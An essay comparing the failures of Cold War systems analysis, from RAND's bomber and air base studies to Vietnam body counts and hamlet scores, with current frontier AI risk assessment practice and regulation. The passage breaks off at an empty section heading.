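# Failures of Cold War systems analysis and their lessons for AI risk assessment

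## What systems analysis was, and how AI risk is assessed

Systems analysis is a method for choosing between whole alternatives, such as two bomber forces or two air defence plans, by comparing what each would cost and achieve, usually with a mathematical model. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the method for the US Air Force from the late 1940s, and in the 1960s it spread through the Pentagon and into civilian policy. Some of the studies improved American defence at little cost, but others misled the people who relied on them. AI developers, and the governments that regulate them, now attempt something similar when they use tests and models to estimate in advance how much harm an AI system could do.

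### From operations research to systems analysis

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, in which scientists during the Second World War advised commanders on how to use the equipment they already had. The aim was usually clear. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a draft textbook from RAND, list typical problems, such as how many ships to put in a convoy, how far apart to space them, and from what altitude to bomb. The scientists' advice often departed from existing practice and worked better, which Kahn and Mann attribute mainly to how new the equipment was. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old, so an admiral of that time could spend a career learning to fight such a ship. In the 1940s, nobody had long experience with much of the equipment, so almost any honest, competent person with pencil and paper could find something useful.

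General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep scientists at work on such questions after the war. As Hounshell recounts in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), Project RAND began work by March 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. Two years later, RAND became an independent non-profit organisation because Douglas's managers feared that the apparent conflict of interest would hurt the company's bids for Air Force contracts. The Air Force was RAND's main funder until 1962.

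RAND's mathematicians hoped to build a complete "science of warfare", but they repeatedly faced what they called the specification problem. They had to decide exactly what the analyst should maximise, and whether anyone could be sure of finding a maximum in something as uncertain as a nuclear war. RAND's first large systems analysis, a 1950 bomber study, failed. Narrower studies in the following years succeeded and established RAND's reputation, and Robert McNamara brought the method into the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961.

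Systems analysis differed from operations research mainly in its longer time horizon. The RAND economist Charles Hitch explained why this mattered in a lecture for Air Force officers, published as *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955). An analyst choosing a wartime bomber formation could take the aircraft, bombs, targets and enemy defences as given, but for an analyst planning a force ten years ahead, all of these were variables. Ten variables with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ combinations, just over a thousand; with four values each, they give 4¹⁰, more than a million. Analysts therefore had to decide which variables mattered and drop the rest, and Hitch conceded that they did this mostly by "sheer judgment".

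### The steps of a study

Hitch names five elements that every such study contains, and one of his examples shows them at a small scale. In the early 1950s RAND studied how heavily to arm interceptors, the fighters that would meet Soviet bombers headed for American cities. Existing armament gave each interceptor an estimated 50% chance of destroying a bomber it met. Experienced officers thought this excellent because nothing in the last war had come close to it.

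1. *Objective*: what the decision-maker wants to achieve. Here it was to stop one massive atomic raid, or at most a few. In the last war a defender could wear an attacker down over many raids; against atomic bombs there might be no second raid.
2. *Alternatives*: the different ways of achieving it. The Air Force could keep the existing armament or load more.
3. *Costs*: the resources each alternative uses. Nearly all the money went on buying and operating the aircraft that carried the rockets into position. Even lavish spending on armament barely changed the total.
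4. *Model*: the equations, or simpler reasoning, that connect the choice to its results. Heavier armament raised the chance of a kill by nearly half, so from 50% to a little under 75%. The extra weight reduced the aircraft's performance by about 5%, with a negligible effect on kills.
5. *Criterion*: the rule that ranks the alternatives. Here it was, in effect, the most bombers destroyed for a given budget.

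If a hundred interceptors each met one bomber, the old armament would bring down about fifty bombers and the new one nearly seventy-five, at almost the same cost. Hitch admitted that the answer did not need an elaborate study, and that some officers had probably reached it without one. But the Air Force changed its doctrine only after RAND presented the analysis.

The criterion is usually the hardest of the five. Military aims such as deterring a war have no unit of measurement, so the analyst needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim. Choosing a good proxy is the criterion problem. The best air force for a thermonuclear war is a poor one for small wars on the periphery, and calculation can't determine which war to prepare for. Hitch wrote that after eight years of work on this problem, RAND had found rules about which criteria to avoid but few about which to use.

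Hitch defended the method by arguing that these difficulties belong to the problems themselves. A general who decides by intuition also has to guess at the enemy's plans and weigh one kind of war against another, though less visibly. This argument seems right but incomplete, and Hitch also granted that, judged by results, the case for analysing very broad questions was still "comparatively unproved".

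### Four ways an analysis can mislead a decision

A decision can turn out badly despite sound analysis, because of bad luck or because the people in charge ignored the advice. Blaming the analysis requires showing that the decision-makers relied on it and that a corrected version, using what people could have known at the time, would have supported a different choice. Different kinds of failure also leave different evidence.

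Metric fixation means basing decisions on a proxy after it has stopped tracking the goal. Showing that it happened requires a second measure of the goal, independent of the proxy and from the same period, that moved in the opposite direction while decisions continued to follow the proxy. The case is stronger if people had also begun to change their behaviour or their reporting to improve the number. A proxy that rose before a war was lost is not enough evidence, since the war may have been lost for other reasons.

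It is harder to judge when an analysis has neglected what cannot be counted, because every model leaves things out. Hitch thought that most failed analyses went wrong in choosing what to include, either by burying the question in useless detail or by excluding a factor on which the decision depended. In one of his examples, analysts can set aside the rest of strategy when they compare a bigger bomber with refuelling in the air as ways to extend range. They cannot do so when deciding whether to base bombers overseas or in the United States, because foreign bases have political value and political risks that a study of bombing efficiency omits. An omission counts as misleading a decision if people at the time knew of the missing factor and even a rough estimate of it would have reversed the ranking of the options.

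Institutional capture occurs when the interests of those who fund, inform or employ an assessor shape its findings. Kahn and Mann warned that, at worst, an explicit quantitative argument is an elaborate rationalisation of a position somebody had already taken. Taking a sponsor's money is weak evidence of capture, because a funded assessor can still resist its sponsor. Hounshell reports that in 1962 the Air Force, under pressure from Congress, tried to rein in RAND. RAND's president replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it, and the Air Force gave way. Stronger evidence would be drafts that changed after the sponsor objected, or assessors with different sponsors who read the same data and each reached the answer that suited their own sponsor.

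The fourth failure, false precision, is stating a result more exactly than its inputs allow. Hitch gives the example of a study that depends on ten uncertain factors, where the analyst's best guess at each has a 60% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A plan based on that single set of guesses ignores more than 99% of the possible futures. Rough calculations can still be useful. When RAND compared ways of getting bombers to targets deep in the Soviet Union, some came out two to five times better than others that had enthusiastic backers, and a gap that large can remain even after allowing for considerable error. The failure occurs when the realistic range of error is wider than the gap between the alternatives and decision-makers treat the gap as real. A single missed forecast proves little, since an event with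 a stated chance of 10% should happen one time in ten.

### The tools of AI risk assessment

Most current AI risk assessment concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The basic tool is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, often something dangerous. Evaluators may have a model try to break into a computer network, or check whether it can correct a novice's mistakes in handling a pathogen. The score measures performance under test conditions, so it is a proxy for harm in the world.

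Developers use capability thresholds to turn such scores into decisions. A developer describes in advance a level of dangerous ability and promises to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches it. In Hitch's terms, this threshold is part of the criterion. Sixteen developers signed such commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and many have since published frameworks that set out their thresholds.

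Assessors write threat models to explain how an ability would lead to harm, which scores do not show. A threat model describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and against which defences. For a cyberattack, it might follow a criminal group from choosing a victim to collecting a ransom, and mark the steps where an AI model would help.

Numerical risk models put figures on those steps. In a made-up example, twenty groups attempt an attack each year, and 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it, so AI adds one successful attack a year. That difference is the uplift, the extra success or reach that an AI system gives someone attempting harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading proposals for such models. One estimates likelihood and damage scenario by scenario. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability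 of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so assessors can update the whole estimate when a new test result or incident arrives. Its weakness is that someone has to supply all those probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as evaluation results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluator can report a score without interpreting it, but the writer of a safety case has to explain why the score and the safeguards together support the conclusion. Critics can then challenge specific parts of that reasoning.

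None of this is settled practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most standards for managing AI risk date from when systems were narrow and single-purpose, and that the practices now emerging for frontier models often fit poorly with established risk management. Their review begins with planning, where the criterion problem recurs because an organisation must decide how it will measure success and how much risk it will accept.

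### What the rules require

In the European Union, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its drafters wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only five to fifteen companies would fall under the obligations.

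A company that signs the Code commits to using most of the tools above. Before it puts a model on the market, it must identify the systemic risks, write scenarios for each, run evaluations, model and estimate the risks, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess again. It must define tiers of risk in advance and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It also sends its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

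California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that in Europe, by contrast, the comparable disclosures go to regulators.

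The statute also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

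*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence: companies design their own risk management and disclose the results, and government bodies check their claims. So far the checking is less developed than the disclosure. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly outside audit of whether each company keeps to its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The audit duty starts in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has meanwhile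 created a voluntary tier of accredited auditors, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

All these rules are vague about method. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is.

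### Who has compared the two fields

Jackson and colleagues trace AI risk modelling back to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, and draw particular inspiration from the first full reactor risk assessment, from 1975. They also say the likeness is limited, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts might break, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings.

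Some people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe have compared themselves with the RAND analysts, because both groups were clever people who wanted to prevent the destruction of the world and doubted that their society could handle the danger sanely. The comparison relies on *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who describes colleagues carrying on much as before after new intelligence had disproved a central premise of their work. One insider's recollection is weak evidence about a whole institution, and weaker evidence about a different field sixty years later. The two groups' positions also differ, since RAND advised the Air Force on weapons that other firms would build, while most risk reports on frontier models come from the companies that want to release them.

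## RAND's bomber study of 1950

RAND's first large systems analysis was a plan for a first strike on the Soviet Union with atomic bombs. The Air Force requested it after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than anyone in the American military had predicted. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who had worked with John von Neumann on a game-theory model of a duel between a submarine and a destroyer, led the team, which finished the "Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis" in 1950. The team was proud of the result, but Air Force officers hated it. RAND's economists spent much of the next decade on the problem it had exposed.

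### How the study worked

Paxson had set up a room at RAND for simulating combat between aircraft. The team put the results into hundreds of equations, along with variables for supply, procurement and bases, and calculated the outcome for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. According to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (2013), the team used the main model to look for the combination that would do the most damage with a fixed sum of money and a fixed amount of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in atomic bombs. The team assumed there would be only one strike.

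The top-ranked force was a huge fleet of cheap, propeller-driven bombers, much like those of the Second World War. Many would carry no atomic bomb and would fly as decoys to overwhelm the Soviet defences. Losses would be heavy, but enough bombs would reach their targets.

RAND compared 400,000 combinations, but this did not test the assumptions that all of them shared. The models of air combat had given at least one warning sign by predicting a kill ratio of 60%, when experience in the war suggested that 2% was more realistic.

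### Bombs, repeat strikes and crews

A made-up example shows how much such assumptions can matter. Suppose the Air Force has $3 billion to spend. Bomber A costs $10 million, and half of those sent reach the target. Bomber B costs $30 million, and 90% reach it. The money buys 300 of bomber A, which deliver 150 bombs, or 100 of bomber B, which deliver 90. Measured by bombs delivered per dollar, A is better.

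Now suppose the country has only 100 bombs and each aircraft carries one. A hundred A bombers would deliver 50 bombs and a hundred B bombers would deliver 90, so the ranking reverses. The 200 spare A bombers could fly as decoys, but A would deliver more bombs than B only if the decoys raised the bomb carriers' chance of getting through from 50% to more than 90%.

Historians disagree about how Paxson's team handled the shortage of bombs. Hounshell writes that the analysis ignored it entirely, although the American stockpile of fissile material was tiny. Banzhaf writes that the analysis assumed a fixed limit on fissile material, and cites a 1950 memorandum in which the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer complained that this limit was unnecessary. Banzhaf's version seems more likely, because it draws on a complaint made inside RAND at the time and explains the decoys. A planner with plenty of bombs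 would have had little reason to send up aircraft without them. Hounshell could still be partly right if the limit was far above the real stockpile.

Hirshleifer objected to how the study handled time. The number of bombs is fixed for a strike next month, but a new bomber force takes years to build, and over those years money can also buy more fissile material. Because the team held the material fixed while allowing a large budget, it had money left over that could buy little except decoys. The scarcity of bombs mattered, but the right way to treat it depended on the assumed date of the war.

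The assumption of a single strike had a similar effect. In the example, suppose bombs are plentiful again and every aircraft that reaches its target returns and flies again. After three strikes, A is still slightly ahead, with about 263 bombs delivered to B's 244. But fewer than 40 A bombers remain, compared with 73 B bombers, and B overtakes A on the fourth strike.

The study's best-remembered omission is its treatment of air crews. Banzhaf finds that the main model gave their lives zero weight, apparently because nobody could see how to quantify them. The team could count deaths, since one of its three alternative models minimised the lives lost per unit of damage, but it had no way to add them to dollar costs.

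Counting the crews might not have changed the recommendation. If each bomber in the example has a crew of ten, a single strike with A loses 1,500 airmen, and a strike with B loses 100. If the planners add a price for each airman lost to the cost of the force, A still delivers a bomb more cheaply until that price passes $1.5 million, or 15% of the price of the aircraft. These figures are invented, and a planner might well set a higher price. But a study can count crews and still recommend the cheap bomber if it keeps the assumptions of a single strike and plentiful bombs.

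### What the Air Force objected to

Several of the Air Force's objections were sound. Its officers did not believe that a war would consist of one strike. They also pointed out that Paxson's team had confined the bombers to bases in North America, whereas the war plans used forward bases overseas for refuelling. Banzhaf notes that both assumptions tilted the comparison towards propeller aircraft. Many of the senior officers had been pilots, so they took the omission of crews from the analysis as an insult as well as an error.

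General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Senate committees that a bomber needing two or three mid-air refuellings could fly two or three missions a month, while one with better-placed bases could fly 15 or 20. The force would have to be five or six times as large to make up the difference. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, which quotes Vandenberg, concedes that RAND's major systems analyses had made little use of work on how a campaign develops over time.

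Other objections look more like matters of taste. Hounshell describes pilots as wanting a bomber that far outperformed existing aircraft, whereas RAND had proposed a mass-produced version of the last war's bomber. Some pilots had doubted from the start that academics could contribute anything to strategy. Liking fast jets is not evidence that they are the better purchase, but in this case it led to the same choice as the sound objections, because an aircraft that survives is worth more in a long campaign.

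RAND rushed out a second study under Paxson's assistant, Edward Quade. It dealt only with which type of bomber to buy, corrected a mistake by allowing for several strikes, and used the Air Force's own plan of attack. Using the sponsor's plan is harder to judge, because it made the study more realistic but also ruled out questioning the plan itself.

The Air Force did not build Paxson's fleet. By 1954 its programme for the later 1950s relied on about 1,600 B-47 jet bombers. The 1950 study's analysis failed, but it did not mislead anyone into a purchase, and the main damage was to RAND's reputation.

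### The criterion problem

Hirshleifer thought the omission of the crews stemmed from a lack of prices. A company can maximise its profit because its costs and revenues are both in dollars. A bombing plan has no such prices, since neither airmen nor damage to an enemy can be bought on a market.

Hitch explained in 1955 why wartime operations research could usually avoid this difficulty. An analyst choosing a bomber formation could ask which destroyed the most targets for given losses, or which lost the fewest aircraft for given destruction, and get the same answer. An analyst planning a future force has no such shortcut, and Hitch warned that using a bad one "is equivalent to answering the wrong question".

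A bad criterion can look sensible. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst, gave an example in a 1958 lecture, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*. If the aim is to protect the bomber force, and plans are judged by how many bombers survive an enemy attack on their bases, the best plan is to take the bombers apart and bury the pieces under concrete in the Antarctic. The bombers would survive but would be no threat to the enemy. Wohlstetter added that people proposed milder versions of this all the time, such as plans that saved bombers on the ground but gave up more than they saved to pay for tanker aircraft.

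RAND's economists tried several ways round the problem. One was sub-optimisation, which means studying a smaller question in which the things being compared are alike, and holding the rest fixed. Where lives and dollars both varied, the analyst could work out the lowest cost for each level of casualties and leave the choice among these combinations to the Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Six of the economists, including Hitch and Hirshleifer, thought in 1951 that this second method gave up too much. Banzhaf quotes their argument that choosing one of the combinations reveals a rate of exchange between lives and dollars. If officers stated that rate early, designers could use it in designing the bomber. Hirshleifer had already sketched how to find such a rate. Training a replacement airman might cost $10,000, but if the country would rather lose $15,000 of equipment than lose the man,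 then, "cold-blooded as it may sound", the higher figure is the one to use.

By 1960 Hitch and Roland McKean had rejected a general price for a life. They wrote that court awards, lost earnings and past decisions might each help with a particular problem, but that none gave a valid measure of a life's value. Their position seems to suit the 1950 study better, because Paxson's team already had a model of lives lost per unit of damage and could have shown the Air Force the casualties next to the costs without pricing lives. Others kept looking for a price. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and government agencies now use the resulting "value of a statistical life" when they assess safety rules.

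### Alchian and Kessel's warning

Even with a good criterion, a planner still has to decide how to deal with an uncertain future. Hitch gave an example of this too, which Wohlstetter reproduced. One bomber force depends on overseas bases and destroys 100 targets if they are available, but only 20 if they are not. The other flies from the United States and destroys 50 targets in either case. If there is a 90% chance of having the bases, the first force destroys 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 targets on average. A planner who goes by the average will choose it, while one who fears the worst case will prefer the force based in the United States. Hitch said that there was no satisfactory general rule for deciding between them.

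Two RAND economists, Alchian and Kessel (1954), drew a harsher conclusion in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*. They warned that such analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft, unless people used them in a different environment from the one at the time. This qualification puts much of the blame on how organisations used the studies.

Armen Alchian explained the reasoning in a critique from his years at RAND, which the procurement blog Acquisition Talk summarises in *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian*. A systems analysis works out what follows from the information put into it, but does not make a decision. When that information is uncertain, it is sensible to pay for several different weapons as a kind of insurance. An organisation that simply chooses the winner of the analysis will buy too little of this insurance. Alchian wanted the Air Force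 to develop a "menu" of weapons, though he admitted that critics would later be able to show that most of them had been useless and had wasted millions of dollars.

Paxson's study fits this description well, since it recommended a single kind of force based on a single set of assumptions about the war. But Alchian and Hitch disagreed less than it appears. Hitch also advised developing more types of equipment than the Air Force would buy in quantity, since development was relatively cheap, and choosing among them once more was known. Alchian accepted that one binding choice brings great gains for some problems, and that nobody could calculate the ideal amount of diversity. The argument shows how an analysis can do harm. Whether the harm usually exceeds the good has to be judged from the record, and RAND's next two large studies support different answers.

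### The air defence study

Edward Barlow was preparing a study of how to defend the United States against bombers when the Air Force's anger reached RAND. The first draft of the proposal was about 100 pages long, with a great deal of mathematics and some dangerously simple assumptions, such as that the enemy would attack only once and without submarines. RAND cut the proposal to 16 pages and took out the boasts about scientific method. Banzhaf quotes Barlow admitting that analysts tend not to seriously consider whatever they cannot yet treat quantitatively.

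The team also became more open about its assumptions. In March 1951, before the full report was ready, RAND sent the Air Force a statement of the main ones and invited officers to scrutinise them and the data (RAND 1951). This was an improvement on presenting a finished answer, but the inputs still went out of date. RAND warned in a note to the final report that its costs mostly came from 1949 and 1950, and that aircraft and missiles had since become more expensive for reasons beyond general inflation.

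The study still failed as a general method for planning air warfare. Afterwards, RAND decided to attempt "no further broad systems analysis" in this field and to look for component problems whose solutions would bring large gains, according to an internal document that Hounshell quotes. The interceptor armament problem that Hitch described was of this kind because its answer did not depend on a theory of the whole war.

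### The air base study

The best known of the narrower studies, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), was about where the Air Force should base its bombers and how it should refuel them. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues took the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961 as given. They started from the Air Force's earlier plan, which kept most of the bombers on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime and sent nearly all the medium bombers to about 70 overseas bases once a war began.

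The team traced the effects of a base's distance from its targets, from the best points for entering Soviet defences, from its sources of supply, and from the places where the enemy could launch an attack on it. Moving a base closer to the Soviet Union saved fuel and tankers but exposed the bombers to attack on the ground. The team compared four broad systems by the damage each could do while under attack.

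| Wartime system | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Bombers operate from forward bases overseas | Cheap to reach targets, but an attack could seriously damage most of the force on the ground |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases further back | Still more vulnerable than any system with its operating bases in the United States, even with better defences |
| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel in the air | Less vulnerable, but so expensive that total striking power falls drastically |
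| Bombers operate from the United States and refuel on the ground overseas | Greatest destructive power; each bomber spends little time within easy reach of attack |

The difference in cost came largely from fuel, the cheapest and bulkiest thing a bomber needs. An air-refuelled force has to fly its fuel across the world in wartime, but Wohlstetter pointed out that a ground-refuelled force can send fuel ahead by slow freighter in peacetime.

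The narrower question helped because the options all used the same planned bombers and had some bases in the United States. The team could therefore rank them by targets destroyed for a fixed budget without deciding what an air force is for. Paxson's team had tried to settle the aircraft, the bombs and the attack in one calculation. Wohlstetter also thought the team didn't need to find the best possible system, only one clearly better than what the Air Force would otherwise accept.

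The second strength was a deliberate bias against the team's own conclusion. Wohlstetter and colleagues found ground refuelling cheaper even after adding the costs of defending the refuelling bases, expected damage from enemy attacks, and stockpiling and protecting extra fuel. They also assumed that refuelling a whole intercontinental force in the air was feasible. RAND called this an *a fortiori* argument, meaning that if an option wins on assumptions that favour its rival, it wins by more on fairer ones. Suppose air refuelling costs 100 for a given job and ground refuelling costs 70, and the analyst adds 20 to the cost of ground refuelling for possible damage. Ground refuelling still wins, by 90 to 100, and if a critic shows that 20 is too much, the gap widens. A critic who thinks the damage would cost 40 can still overturn the result, so the method works only if the analyst is generous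 enough to the rival. It also doesn't protect against factors that nobody has thought of.

The study was weakest on politics, and Hitch's warning about foreign bases applies to it. Wohlstetter and colleagues argued that there were enough possible sites abroad to insure against losing some, so the choice of system could rest on costs and military effectiveness. This argument was easier to accept because their preferred system kept overseas bases as refuelling stops and did not depend on any one country.

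Hounshell calls the study perhaps the most famous of RAND's systems studies and the one with the biggest impact on Air Force policy up to 1962. Its exact effect is hard to determine because, by the report's own account, the Air Force's programme already contained many elements of the recommended system and was moving closer to it. Some of that movement may have been a response to RAND, since the team had begun presenting its results before the report came out, but the report does not separate RAND's influence from changes the Air Force was already making.

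The findings also soon went out of date. Protecting the bombers at home depended on flying them away when radar warned of an attack, and a ballistic missile would leave almost no time for that. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, a follow-up from the same year, put the final warning from improved radars at two and a half to three minutes. The paper concluded that even if the Air Force carried out all of RAND's recommendations, a fairly modest number of intercontinental missiles could give the Soviet Union high confidence of destroying most of the bomber force.

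## Body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

In Vietnam, American officials used numbers to judge a war already under way, whereas RAND's analysts had compared forces for a hypothetical one. The officials counted enemy dead to see whether they were wearing the enemy down, and graded thousands of hamlets to see whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining control of the countryside. Both measures misled people, though the hamlet grades were better than their reputation. Some of the sharpest criticism of the strategy behind the body count came from the Pentagon's own systems analysts, although many critics blame systems analysis for the reliance on numbers.

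### Why the Army counted enemy dead

In the Second World War, commanders could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how the Allies in Normandy counted the troops they had ashore, the ground they held and the Germans they had killed or captured. South Vietnam had no front line, and the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents, drew much of their strength from villages. Holding ground no longer showed that an army was winning, so American officers needed another way to measure progress.

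In February 1966, Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, met General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces in Vietnam, at a summit in Honolulu. The goals they gave him for the year included raising the share of people living in secure areas, denying bases to the Viet Cong, and destroying enemy forces as fast as the enemy could field them. Westmoreland gave priority to destroying enemy forces because he thought that pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, could not begin in earnest until his troops had broken the large enemy units.

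Planners called the moment when enemy losses overtook replacements the crossover point. Suppose, using invented figures, that the enemy has 240,000 soldiers, loses 10,000 a month and replaces 8,000. The Americans have passed the crossover point, but the enemy force shrinks by only 2,000 a month and could last another ten years. The enemy could also avoid battle for a while, cut losses to 6,000 a month and start growing again. Even with an accurate count, the theory could work only if the Americans were able to inflict heavy losses on an enemy who did not want to fight, and to keep doing so for longer than the enemy would tolerate.

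Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows why commanders liked the body count anyway. On one day in November, American forces reported 170 enemy casualties for one American killed and 23 wounded. General William DePuy, who had taken charge of the fighting, was extremely satisfied with the results. But the body count could not measure the Viet Cong's political organisation in the villages. Daddis argues that this organisation kept the Viet Cong going and that the Americans overlooked it while they hunted for enemy units.

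### How units produced the count

After a fight, the unit reported the number of enemy dead up the chain of command to Westmoreland's headquarters, where analysts used computers to process the totals. According to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the American military has assessed its operations, the count was the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. Many of the numbers were wrong because soldiers often could not confirm how many people they had killed, some units included civilians, and others inflated their figures to please their superiors.

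Superiors judged officers by the body counts those officers reported. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points out that Army officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. Winning support for the government in a district took much longer, but an aggressive officer could raise the body count within weeks. An anecdote in the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) illustrates the pressure. When a colonel discussing his body count told a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, the general replied that brigade commanders weren't, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

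Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division carried out under General Julian Ewell, is the worst case that Askonas describes. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Weapons are only a rough check on how many of the dead were combatants, since soldiers can hide them or lose them in water. But Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010) recounts that American advisers accused the division of driving up its count by killing civilians with helicopter gunships and artillery. Officials responsible for pacification were furious because the operation undid years of their work. Ewell's superiors nevertheless promoted him. This comes close to a clear case of metric fixation, because people at the time had separate evidence that the count no longer measured progress toward the goal, and the Army kept rewarding high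 counts.

It is less clear how wrong the national total was. Scripps News' *Body counts didn't mean success in Vietnam, won't with ISIS* reports that the United States claimed to have killed more than 950,000 enemy soldiers by the end of the war, and that Pentagon officials later admitted the figure was inflated by up to a third. Askonas thinks the error at headquarters was probably no more than 15% or 20%, because the largest share of the deaths came from artillery and bombing, for which the estimates were more cautious than those of small patrols. Both could be partly right, since a total that includes many civilians can still be roughly correct if it also misses many soldiers whose bodies nobody found.

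Askonas also rejects the idea that Westmoreland watched only the body count. Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 measures, and its main problem was that nobody knew which ones mattered. On this account, the American command made its worst mistakes about the other half of the crossover calculation. It greatly underestimated the losses the enemy would accept and the enemy's ability to limit those losses by refusing battle, and even a perfectly honest body count would not have corrected either mistake.

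### What the generals said afterwards

Douglas Kinnard, the retired general whose obituary contains the anecdote, had been chief of operations analysis at Westmoreland's headquarters. In 1974, by then a professor of political science, he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and promised them anonymity. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*. Frank Jones reports in a retrospective on the book for the US Army War College that 64% of the generals, or about 111, completed the questionnaire.

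Of those who replied to Kinnard, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, the number of enemy killed for each soldier lost on the American side, a misleading way to estimate progress. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command.

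The survey may exaggerate the generals' distrust of the counts, since angry generals may have been keener to reply and all of them knew by 1974 how badly the war had gone. But the 61% who called the counts often inflated were about 68 of the 111 who replied. Even if every general who did not reply had trusted the counts, those 68 would still be nearly 40% of the whole group. The generals also had little reason to admit the inflation, since the false reports had passed through their own commands.

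### How the hamlet system worked

McNamara also wanted better information about the countryside, so in October 1966 he asked the CIA to design a computer-based system for measuring pacification. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* traces the idea to a paper system that the Marines had developed in 1965, which covered even villagers' attitudes to the government. According to Young's *Computing War Narratives* (2017), the CIA received the request on a Monday and McNamara approved its proposal that Friday. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 and eventually covered more than 12,000 hamlets, the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village.

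The original version worked as follows.

1. Each month the American adviser in a district, usually an Army officer, filled in a worksheet for every hamlet there. It had eighteen indicators, three for each of six factors. Half of the factors concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defences. The others concerned development, such as local government, schools, medical care and public works.
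2. The adviser gave each indicator a grade from A, the best, to E, with the help of written descriptions. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled went into a separate category.
3. The grades became numbers, from 5 for an A down to 1 for an E, and their average gave the hamlet's overall score.
4. Advisers at the province level reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where staff fed them into a computer. The computer combined the scores into figures for districts, provinces and the whole country. Senior officials usually saw the share of the population living in hamlets with a C or better, which they called "relatively secure".

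Averaging the scores hid important differences between hamlets. A hamlet that scored 4 on each security factor and 2 on each development factor would average 3 and get a C, and so would a hamlet with those scores reversed. But the first would be fairly safe and have no school, while the second would have a new clinic and guerrillas coming at night, so a commander would want to treat them differently.

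A later set of criteria, described in an article in Small Wars Journal, avoided this trade-off. A hamlet counted as under government control only if it had both adequate security forces and a working administration that stayed there day and night, however many clinics it had.

### The Army's test of the hamlet scores

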